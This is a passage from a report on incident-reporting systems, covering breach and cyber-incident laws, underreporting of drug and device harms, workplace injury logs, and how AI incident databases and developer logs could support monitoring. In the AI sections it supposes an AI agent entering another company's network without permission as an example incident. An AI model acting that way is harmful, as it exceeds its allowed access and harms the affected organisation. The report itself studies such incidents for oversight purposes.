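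NHTSA planned to publish a first request for comments in October 2026, and Morrison wants to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. On that schedule, a final standard would come up to seven and a half years after the order, and manufacturers would normally get more time to comply. NHTSA has also moved to delay its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking by two years, as it announced in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. That rule drew on national crash statistics rather than on reports filed under the order.

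International rulemaking moved faster. On June 24, 2026, the United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for a United Nations technical regulation on automated driving. It would require manufacturers to make a documented case that their cars are safe and to keep monitoring them on the road. The vote commits the United States to consider the regulation through its own rulemaking process, but does not make it binding on American manufacturers.

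## Data breach and cyber incident notification laws

Unlike the US crash-reporting order, which was written to help a regulator find defects, data breach laws began as a way to warn people that a stranger might have their personal information. The records that researchers, insurers and officials now use are largely a by-product of those warnings.

### How warning letters became evidence

California's SB 1386, which took effect in 2003, was the first breach notification law. It required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians quickly about any breach that exposed information useful for identity theft. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill, also wanted to give organisations a reason to secure their databases, according to the working version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti.

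A firm's duty depends on where its customers live, not where it is based. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians of a breach that affected about 163,000 people across the country. Eight more states' laws took effect that year and 19 in 2006. By 2018 every state had one, as Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) show in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*

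Nonprofits began compiling known breaches into databases, which are far from complete. *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten, 2017) reports that the Identity Theft Resource Center listed 783 breaches for 2014, while the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse listed 330. By 2017, firms had to notify the attorney general in 22 states, but only seven states published the details.

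### Triggers and deadlines in later laws

Later laws send reports to regulators or investors as well. The table gives the main terms of each law as adopted.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law (2018) | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority |
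| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive (2022) | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed sector, such as energy or health | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National authority or response team |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule (2023) | An incident that a listed company judges important to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |
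| CIRCIA, the US law on critical infrastructure (2022; reporting rule not final) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing the incident occurred; 24 hours after paying | CISA |
| China's incident reporting measures (2025) | An incident above set levels of severity | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most other organisations | Cyberspace regulators, police or sector authorities |

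The GDPR also requires organisations to tell the people affected when a breach threatens their rights, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023) explain in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches to regulators from 72 hours to 96 and limiting those reports to high-risk breaches.

The SEC's four-day reporting period starts only when a company decides that an incident matters to investors. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but two companies with similar breaches could still report weeks apart.

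#### CIRCIA's unfinished rule

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 because attacks such as the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack had raised concerns. Until then, the government had relied on victims to report attacks voluntarily, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

The act left much of the detail to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, but many companies wanted a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule and later targets of May and September 2026. The rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

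More than four and a half years after the act passed, most critical infrastructure companies therefore still do not have to report anything under it. Mascellino writes that only federal civilian agencies currently have to report to CISA, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) separately ordered major pipeline operators to do so in 2021.

#### Whether China's rules reach AI incidents

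China's cyber incident reporting measures took effect on November 1, 2025. Convergence Analysis (2024) examined an earlier draft, which did not mention frontier AI models but would have covered some of the harm they might cause, such as direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $694,000) or a failure of water or power supplies for more than 100,000 people. The draft would have applied to such harm whether it was caused by an AI system, a criminal or a broken server.

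If an AI agent had entered a company's network and left without doing much damage, the incident would probably have fallen below those reporting thresholds. China's generative AI rules separately require providers to report illegal content, which is a different kind of problem.

### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues tested whether the state laws protected people. They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states, grouped into 16 half-year periods from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

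Suppose complaints rose from 100 to 110 in a state without a law, and from 100 to 104 in a state that had just adopted one. If the second state would otherwise have followed the same trend as the first, its law prevented six complaints, or about 5.5%. The study applied this reasoning to every state at once with a model of roughly this form:

log(complaints) = *b* × law + state effect + period effect + other factors

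"Law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect accounts for national trends. The other factors include income, unemployment and complaints about other kinds of fraud.

The working version of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* found that the laws were associated with about 5.7% fewer complaints (*b* = −0.057, 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The published version (2011) puts the reduction at 6.1%. A 2008 version, which used fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier gave that early estimate as 2%.

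The researchers found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws sooner, so high crime rates probably did not drive the result. A new law might make people more aware of identity theft and more likely to complain about it, but the result held when the researchers accounted for newspaper coverage.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. The published abstract describes the 6.1% as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but the working version models all reported identity theft. If breaches cause 35% of known cases, the upper limit given in the abstract, the laws would have had to prevent about 17% of breach-related theft to reduce the total by 6.1%. That is a large effect for notification letters, which many people ignored. Fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

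Later studies had different results. Vaaler and Greenwood studied the period from 2005 to 2019 and found that the laws did not reduce the number of breaches or of records exposed. But breach counts are a poor test because the laws also make more breaches public. If a law cut breaches from 100 to 50 but doubled the share that became public from 30% to 60%, a database would show 30 breaches both before and after the law. Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts for this reason.

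Vaaler and Greenwood's results are stronger evidence against the laws. They found a drop in the scale of identity theft up to 2010, consistent with the earlier study, but no significant change over the full 15 years.

The effect of breach notification laws on identity theft may depend on what each law requires. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar trend before the law changed. Basic notification laws reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%. Requiring firms to notify state regulators reduced reports by about 10%, as did applying the law to encrypted data. But laws that made firms disclose even low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%.

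Notifying regulators had a larger effect, possibly because a regulator can investigate a firm and recover money for its customers, while someone who receives a letter can do little more than watch their accounts. For basic laws, the evidence supports a small benefit at most, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

### What the records can and cannot show

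Researchers also use breach records to study trends and the distribution of breach sizes. Wei and Heim note that insurers can use incident reports to estimate risks when pricing policies.

Failed attacks are mostly missing from breach notification records, because a firm has nobody to notify if no personal data was exposed. Notification letters may name a broad cause, such as hacking or accidental disclosure, but in 2017 only 15 states specified what a letter had to contain. A regulator would usually have to investigate to learn which safeguard had failed.

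Bisogni and colleagues compare breaches to an iceberg with four layers. Public breaches form the tip. Below it are breaches that firms disclosed only to the people affected or to officials, then those they detected but told nobody about, and finally those nobody detected.

In 2014, notices published by four states accounted for about 40% of the breaches in the Identity Theft Resource Center's list, though those states had only 14% of US firms. If firms everywhere had breaches at the same rate, publishing every state's notices would have nearly tripled the known total. The real increase would probably have been smaller, because the four states' notices also include breaches at firms based elsewhere with customers in those states.

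The third layer includes breaches that firms can legally choose not to disclose. In 39 states, a firm did not have to notify customers if it concluded that they were unlikely to suffer harm, and states with this exemption recorded fewer breaches. The evidence for the deepest layer is indirect. Retailers and similar businesses had the lowest breach rate of any sector but the highest share of breaches caused by hacking, which suggests that they failed to notice many of their other breaches.

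Even well-defended organisations can take a long time to detect an attack. The SolarWinds attackers had access to US government systems for about nine months before anyone found them. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes an analysis of thousands of notices to state attorneys general, which found that the time between an attack and its disclosure grew significantly after 2017. An insurer that ignored this delay would underestimate the number of recent attacks.

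### Measuring how many firms stay silent

The FBI got an unusually direct measure of underreporting when it secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see over seven months whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had contacted law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Many of the victims were schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations. The share may differ for other gangs.

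In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025), the Dutch researchers Meurs, Junger and colleagues estimated the number of unseen attacks by comparing police reports, the records of a company that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs publish stolen data. Between 2019 and 2022, police knew of 48 attacks on large companies, and the gangs' websites listed 19. Ten attacks were on both lists.

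Since police knew of 10 of the 19 attacks on the websites, they might have known of about the same share of all attacks:

48 ÷ (10/19) ≈ 91

This simple version assumes that appearing on one list does not affect a company's chance of appearing on the other. That may be wrong if, say, companies that refuse to pay a ransom are more likely both to call the police and to have their data published. Meurs and colleagues used all three lists and a less restrictive assumption to estimate 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones. They considered their figure for small companies unreliable.

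They report that police heard of 41.4% of the attacks on large companies and 40.2% of those on medium-sized ones, but these percentages match the share of attacks found on any of the three lists. Their counts of police reports alone, 48 and 75, give about 35% and 34%, though under either set of figures police did not hear of most of the attacks.

Some firms don't report breaches because of how they interpret the law. According to *Australia has a cybercrime under-reporting problem*, reported breaches in Australia once fell by 16% over six months, partly because firms hit by ransomware decided that a "lack of evidence" of stolen data meant they had nothing to report. A firm that keeps poor records of its network may never find such evidence, so weak security can make its reporting history look better.

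### From the TJX breach to a security rule

The breach at TJX, a large retailer based in Massachusetts, led to one of the first detailed state rules on how firms must protect personal data. Massachusetts had no breach notification law at the time of the breach.

| Date | Step | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | Hackers first enter TJX's systems | |
| December 2006 | TJX discovers suspicious software | |
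| January 17, 2007 | TJX announces the breach | |
| August 2007 | Massachusetts passes a breach law that orders regulators to write security standards | 7 months |
| September 2008 | The state issues the standards | 20 months |
| March 1, 2010 | The standards take effect after several postponements | 37 months |

Hackers had access to TJX's systems for about 17 months before the company noticed, and Massachusetts took another three years to put a binding rule into effect. Twenty-eight other states already had breach laws by the end of 2006, so Massachusetts might have passed one even without the TJX breach.

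Among other things, the standards require firms to encrypt personal data that they send wirelessly. TJX had used weak encryption on its wireless networks, which is probably how the hackers got in. The public learned this from a 2007 investigation by Canadian privacy commissioners, not from letters to customers. The investigation helped explain what a rule should fix after disclosure had made the breach a political issue.

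US officials acted faster after ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline on May 7, 2021. Twenty days later, the TSA used its existing power to issue emergency security orders to make major pipeline operators report cyber incidents. It announced mandatory protective measures on July 20, but did not propose a permanent regulation until November 2024. As with TJX, officials were responding to one widely publicised attack, not to a pattern in accumulated reports.

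### Candour and liability

A company that finds out why it was hacked creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, customers sued and asked for a report on the causes by Mandiant, a security firm working for the bank. Capital One argued that the report was legally privileged, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over.

In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security for misleading investors, citing employees' messages and presentations about weak security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, but other companies had already seen that internal warnings could be used against them.

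From a lawyer's point of view, the safest report is therefore short and vague, which makes it much less useful for preventing the next attack. Fear of lawsuits is also one reason ransomware victims avoid law enforcement, according to Axios. But hiding a breach is also risky. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing one.

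Governments have tried several ways to make honest reporting safer:

- **Confidentiality.** CISA can protect voluntary reports from public disclosure under a programme for critical infrastructure information.
- **Immunity for sharing.** A 2015 US law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It expired on October 1, 2025, and Congress then revived it only until January 30, 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Companies may hesitate to rely on protection that can lapse.
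- **Limits on punishment.** German law prevents authorities from using a firm's GDPR breach notification to fine that firm without its consent. NIS2 states that the act of notifying does not by itself increase liability.

CIRCIA combines several of these protections. Courts cannot accept a required report as evidence, and regulators generally cannot punish a company using information obtained only from its report. However, the act expressly allows reports to inform new cybersecurity regulations. It tries to separate learning from punishment within a single mandatory system, an approach that Wei and Heim found to be rare.

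CIRCIA's protections cover the incident report but not the underlying facts. Customers can still sue over the breach and seek other evidence, such as the company's server logs, and a listed company may have to describe the same incident publicly to investors within days. Nobody will know whether the protections lead to franker reports until the final rule takes effect.

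## Medicines and medical devices: how much goes unreported

Researchers can measure underreporting better for drug side effects than for cyberattacks, because hospitals keep records of what happened to each patient. Researchers can search those records for harmful reactions and check how many were reported.

Many countries began collecting side-effect reports in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. These systems rely on passive surveillance, in which regulators wait for doctors, pharmacists and patients to report problems they suspect a drug caused. Many people who suspect a problem never report it.

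### How many reactions go unreported

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the reactions found through an intensive search with those officially reported. The median underreporting rate was 94%, meaning that about one reaction in 17 was reported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

Serious reactions did somewhat better, though not everywhere.

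| Studies | Reactions | Median share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| All | All kinds | 94% |
| General practice | All kinds | 95% |
| General practice | More serious | 80% |
| Hospitals | More serious | 95% |
| Studies of a particular drug and reaction | Serious | 85% |

Even very severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually caused by a drug, makes large areas of skin detach. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years. The national reporting programme had received reports of 4% of them. But in an Australian hospital, staff had reported about 72% of severe skin reactions.

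Because of this variation, nobody can estimate the true number of cases by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor. The factor would be about 5.6 if 82% of cases went unreported, and 50 if 98% did. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) found an even wider range in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For statins, which lower cholesterol, the FDA had received between 0.01% and 44% of the expected reports, depending on the side effect. For some other drugs it had received more than 100%, so either the expected number was too low or many reports described problems that the drug had not caused.

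### What hospital records show

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues used three methods to look for harm in the same 795 hospital patients. They looked for every kind of injury from medical care, including infections and surgical injuries as well as drug reactions.

In the most thorough method, nurses and pharmacists read each patient's record for "triggers", such as an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. They investigated any they found, and a doctor confirmed the result.

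| Method | Harmful events found | Events at the highest severity level, death |
|---|---|---|
| Record review | 354 | 4 |
| Automated check of discharge codes | 35 | 4 |
| Voluntary reports by staff | 4 | 0 |

These figures add up to 393, the total for all three methods. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may have reported more than four events. But a fuller review at one hospital supports the low figure. Staff reports there identified none of the patients who suffered harm, while the record review identified 94.9% of them. The researchers also chose hospitals with strong safety programmes, so these were probably not unusually bad at reporting.

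Hospitals may have improved since then. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, examined harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. Hospitals' own systems had missed about half the events, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. However, Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that for another 16% of events it was unclear whether the hospital had recorded them, so the true share missed could be as high as 65%.

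Even when hospitals knew about an event, they often failed to report it to an outside body. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these externally, and they reported five. Of the eight they had to report to a state, they reported one. The other seven included two events that contributed to deaths and two that caused permanent harm. Fifteen events are too few for a precise rate, but they show that hospitals do not always report events when the law requires it.

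The 2012 HHS OIG investigation found that states required reports of 35 of the 293 events in that sample but received three. Hospitals had never recorded most of the other 32 in their own systems.

### Why people do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies. The most common reason for underreporting, found in 86% of the studies, was that professionals did not know how to recognise a reaction, what to report or where to send a report. In 85%, they cited a lack of time or motivation, or put off reporting.

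Those percentages are shares of studies, not of respondents. In studies that asked about lack of knowledge, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason for not reporting. An average of 37% cited difficulty getting a form, although only a third of the studies mentioned it. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 29% of the studies, and an average of 20% of respondents cited it.

Some professionals reported only when they felt sure the drug was responsible. This defeats much of the system's purpose, since a regulator can compare many uncertain reports and notice a pattern that no single doctor could see. Training increased reporting, but the effect faded.

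People who ignore side-effect forms may also ignore surveys about them, and none of the 65 studies described the people who did not respond.

Hospital staff gave the inspector general similar explanations. They had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and recording events like another 18% was not standard practice. The next section covers a different motive, protecting a hospital's reputation or statistics.

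### Medical devices

Device reporting is less voluntary. US hospitals must report deaths that a device may have caused to the FDA and the manufacturer, and manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These requirements did not reveal the danger of power morcellators, which surgeons had used since the 1990s to cut up growths in the womb and remove them through small incisions. If a growth contained an undetected cancer, the blades could spread it through the abdomen.

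The FDA received its first reports of this in December 2013, around the time that a doctor whose own cancer had spread began to campaign publicly. In April 2014 the agency advised against using morcellators for fibroids, and estimated that about one in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had a hidden cancer of this type. A surgeon might never have connected the device with a cancer that appeared months later.

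Reports can also be filed but unavailable to the people who need them. For about twenty years, the FDA let some manufacturers submit summaries of known device problems to a database the public could not see. In 2019, after journalists drew attention to the programme, the FDA ended it and released records of more than five million incidents.

### How to find a signal in incomplete reports

Regulators can find dangerous drugs in incomplete data by comparing the kinds of problems people report. They usually start with a two-by-two table, such as this one with invented numbers.

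| | Liver failure | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports about Drug X, but only 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = (20 ÷ 500) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 8

Low reporting does not necessarily distort this ratio. If doctors reported half as many problems of every kind, all the numbers in the table would halve and the ratio would still be 8. The ratio would also stay the same if doctors watched Drug X more closely because it was new and reported all its side effects twice as often.

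*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested the method on 15 new drugs in the UK. A signal required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and, to screen out differences likely to be due to chance, a chi-squared value of at least 4. This produced 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, which suggests that the method detects real problems. Another 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, leaving 17%, or about 82 signals, to investigate.

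A PRR of 8 does not mean Drug X makes liver failure eight times as likely, because the table does not show how many people took the drug or how many of them stayed well. In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) recommend using such ratios as a first screen, after which experts should read the individual reports. They complain that many published studies treat the ratios as measures of risk, a habit critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

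### When publicity changes who reports

The ratio fails when people become more likely to report a particular combination of drug and problem. Suppose a television programme links Drug X to liver failure, and reports of liver failure increase from 20 to 60. The PRR rises to about 22, even if the drug has harmed nobody else.

Publicity about another drug can hide a signal for Drug X. If the publicity prompts 2,000 new reports of liver failure for that other drug, liver failure's share of reports for all other drugs rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The PRR for Drug X then falls from 8 to 1.6, below the usual threshold, although nothing about Drug X has changed.

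New Zealand had a surge in reports about Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, after its manufacturer changed the formulation in 2007. According to bpac, which advises the country's doctors on prescribing, the national monitoring centre had previously received only 14 reports about the drug's active ingredient. It received 43 about the new version between October 2007 and mid-June 2008, when the media began to cover patients' complaints. By August 4 it had received 419 more, as the pace rose from about one report a week to about 60.

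Many people saw this as a health scare. *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) argues that the coverage improved reporting by encouraging patients to describe reactions that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Both views could be right. About 70,000 people were taking Eltroxin, so even 462 genuine reactions would have affected fewer than 1% of them. A count of reports cannot distinguish people harmed by the new tablets from people who blamed the tablets for an unrelated symptom.

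### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

If two independent lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap can show how many cases both have missed. The formula is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where N is the true number of cases, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on each list, and m is the number on both. Suppose that a regulator has 70 reports of a reaction, a search of hospital records finds 120 cases, and 30 cases are on both lists. The regulator knows about 30 of the hospital's 120 cases, or 25%. If it also knows about 25% of all cases, the total is 70 ÷ 0.25, or 280. The two lists together contain 160 different cases, so both have missed about 120.

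The estimate of ransomware attacks from police records and gangs' websites used the same reasoning and also assumed that the lists were independent. This assumption often fails because severe cases are easier for everyone to notice. The next table shows how 400 cases, rather than 280, could have produced the numbers in the example.

| | True cases | Regulator's list | Hospital list | Both lists |
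|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Mild | 300 | 30 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 400 | 70 | 120 | 30 |

Using the totals alone misses 30% of the cases. Applying the formula separately to each group gives the right answers, 100 and 300, but this works only if researchers know which characteristics matter and have recorded them.

The estimate can also be too high if hospitals that report to one system assume they need not report to another, or if researchers fail to recognise one case under two descriptions, because either mistake makes the overlap too small. With no overlap at all, as in the published totals from Classen and colleagues, the formula cannot produce an estimate because it requires dividing by zero.

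### Vioxx and the limits of side-effect reports

The painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) shows what reports can miss even when millions of people take a drug. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it on September 30, 2004, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The main evidence of that risk came from trials and health records.

| Date | Finding | Type of evidence |
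|---|---|---|
| 2000 | In a trial of about 8,000 people, 20 of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking an older painkiller, naproxen | Trial |
| October 2002 | Patients in Tennessee taking high doses had about 1.7 times the usual rate of serious heart disease | Health records |
| August 2004 | Members of a large Californian health plan had more heart disease on Vioxx than on a similar drug, celecoxib | Health records |
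| September 2004 | In a trial of about 2,600 people, those taking Vioxx had nearly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those taking a placebo | Trial |

The FDA received reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx, but heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis. In the final trial, there were about 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events for every 1,000 people who took Vioxx for a year, compared with about 8 for every 1,000 on the placebo. A doctor treating one of the 15 had no way to know whether Vioxx was responsible. Reports work much better for conditions like toxic epidermal necrolysis, which have few causes other than drugs.

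Slow detection caused only part of the delay. Merck argued that the trial in 2000 might have shown that naproxen protected the heart, not that Vioxx damaged it, and the published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks. The FDA added the findings to Vioxx's label in April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years. A team led by FDA scientist David Graham later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

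### Sentinel, the active alternative

In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the health records of 100 million people by 2012. The FDA began a pilot of the system, called Sentinel, in 2009.

Insurers and health care organisations keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question about a drug, it sends each organisation the same program. The organisation runs the program on its records and returns mostly summary figures, so the FDA does not need a central database of patients. The records show how many people took a drug and for how long, which is the exposure figure that side-effect reports lack.

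The FDA used the pilot early on to study dabigatran, a blood thinner that went on sale in the United States in 2010. The agency had received many reports of serious bleeding. In 2012 it compared new users with people starting warfarin, an older blood thinner, and found that bleeding was no more common with dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding more often with dabigatran because it was new, while few bothered to report a side effect of warfarin they had known about for decades.

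But the first answer was incomplete. A 2014 study of Medicare records, which adjusted for more differences between patients, found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Insurance records also omit much of what affects a person's health, such as smoking and medicines bought without a prescription. And someone usually has to suspect a problem before searching for it, so the FDA still needs side-effect reports to decide what to look for.

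### What the public AI incident databases count

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are the best-known public collections of AI incidents. The OECD monitor searches news coverage. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public, and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database includes near misses, while the OECD definition requires actual harm. The two totals would therefore differ even if both projects found every story.

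On October 13, 2025, the AI Incident Database contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 related reports, mostly news articles. Abraham and colleagues found that its self-driving incidents averaged 7.5 reports each, while its deepfake incidents averaged 3.8. An incident that gets no coverage is unlikely to appear in the database. A car crash on a city street has witnesses and photographs, but when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may never learn that AI was involved.

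Abraham and colleagues also compared the database's self-driving incidents with the collision reports that companies must file in California. If the news reflected how often collisions happened, the two monthly counts should have risen and fallen together. The correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a delay of up to six months did not raise it much.

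They then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the official reports. The results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database's figures seem to include Tesla crashes and incidents outside California, which makes the comparison a little unfair. Even so, its monthly count would have been a poor guide to what was happening on the state's roads.

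This test compares trends and does not measure the share of incidents that the database contains. Estimates by Mengesha and colleagues come closer to measuring that share. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they work out to three database entries per million harmful conversations. But this is not an underreporting rate like those for medicines, because most of those conversations may not have led to a reportable injury.

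People can easily mistake database entries for measurements of risk. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". To estimate exposure to deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a website for sharing software. That number is a poor measure of how often people use those tools, and it leaves out commercial apps.

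### What carries over from medicines to AI

AI incident reports probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as drug reports. If an AI agent enters another company's network without permission, investigators may be able to trace the event to the agent, and a few reports could reveal a serious problem. But ordinary fraud, software errors and mental health crises were common before AI, just as heart attacks were common before any particular drug. For these, an agency would need to compare people who used an AI system with similar people who did not.

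Reporting ratios could help identify a model with an unusual pattern of failures. An agency could check, for instance, whether unauthorised access made up a larger share of the reports about one agent than about others. This would require every report to name the model and version and use the same categories. Drug regulators standardise their categories with a shared medical dictionary. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to every entry.

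Applying the two-list method to the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor would give far too low an estimate of the total number of incidents. Both lists depend on the news, so a widely covered incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither, which would make the overlap large. A better second list would come from a source that does not depend on journalists, such as a sample of system logs or a survey of companies that use AI agents.

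AI also changes faster than medicines. A drug has the same active ingredient for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months, before enough reports arrive to reveal a pattern. But a developer that keeps the old version can run it again in similar conditions to see whether the failure recurs, which doctors can rarely do safely with a dangerous drug reaction.

The greatest advantage for AI incident reporting is that developers often hold detailed logs of what their systems did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public databases usually lack the information needed to explain an agent's failure, such as records of its reasoning and tool use. They want developers to keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Some developers already run automated checks on their logs, and OpenAI found the Medicare portal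 breach by searching its old records.

A version of Sentinel for AI could let companies keep their logs, run a search written by a government agency and return only the totals. That would limit the privacy risk and provide counts of both incidents and exposure. But logs record what a system did and may not show whether anyone was hurt afterwards, which hospital records often do show. Developers also have no central log of how an open-weight model is used when other people run it on their own computers.

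AI developers running the searches would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be looking for faults in their own products. The insurers that supply Sentinel's data do not make the drugs they are checking. An agency would need some way to verify the results, such as having independent auditors repeat a sample of the searches.

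## Workplace and railway injury records: how organisations change the count

Doctors and nurses who don't report a drug reaction are usually short of time or didn't recognise the reaction. An employer who leaves an injury out of the records often has something to gain, because those records can determine who wins a contract, who gets a bonus and which sites inspectors visit. Four practices lower the count without making work any safer.

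| Practice | Example | What the records then contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassifying an event | A manager blames a back injury on an old condition | An entry below the reporting threshold |
| Discouraging reports | A worker expects to lose overtime for reporting a fall | Nothing |
| Moving risk to contractors | A builder hires self-employed roofers | An entry at another firm, or nothing |
| Falsifying records | A foreman finds gas and writes that there was none | An untrue entry |

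An auditor can find a reclassified injury by rereading the employer's files, but to find an injury that a worker never reported, the auditor has to ask workers or check records kept outside the company.

### US employers' injury logs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires about 1.5 million employers to log every work injury that needs more than first aid. In the 2000s it collected injury totals from about 80,000 worksites a year in dangerous industries and used these to choose which sites to inspect. An employer that logged every injury therefore raised its chance of an inspection. OSHA also measured its success by these figures, and officials often cited the fall in the national injury rate, from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 4.2 in 2007.

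*Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined employers' injury logs. The GAO surveyed doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat injured workers. It found that 53% had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% had felt such pressure from workers. More than a third said officials or workers had asked them to give inadequate treatment to keep an injury off the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until one certified that first aid was enough.

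Workers also had reasons not to report injuries. Two-thirds of the practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Half knew of worksites that gave prizes for low injury counts. Most thought these schemes encouraged safe work, but more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes hid injuries because of them.

*Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews 20 US studies in which 20% to 91% of workers had not reported an injury or illness to their managers or an insurance programme. It lists one survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters in which disciplining injured workers was associated with less reporting, while safety incentives were associated with more. Incentives may therefore harm reporting less than discipline does.

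Employers do not have to log injuries to self-employed people. Researchers and union representatives told GAO that some businesses hire independent contractors for this reason, but nobody gave a figure for how many do.

#### Comparing the logs with other records

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its national injury survey on the same logs. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made* cites a study that matched individual cases in the survey with insurance claims in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept people off work, and the insurance system missed more than 180,000. About 69,000 were in neither.

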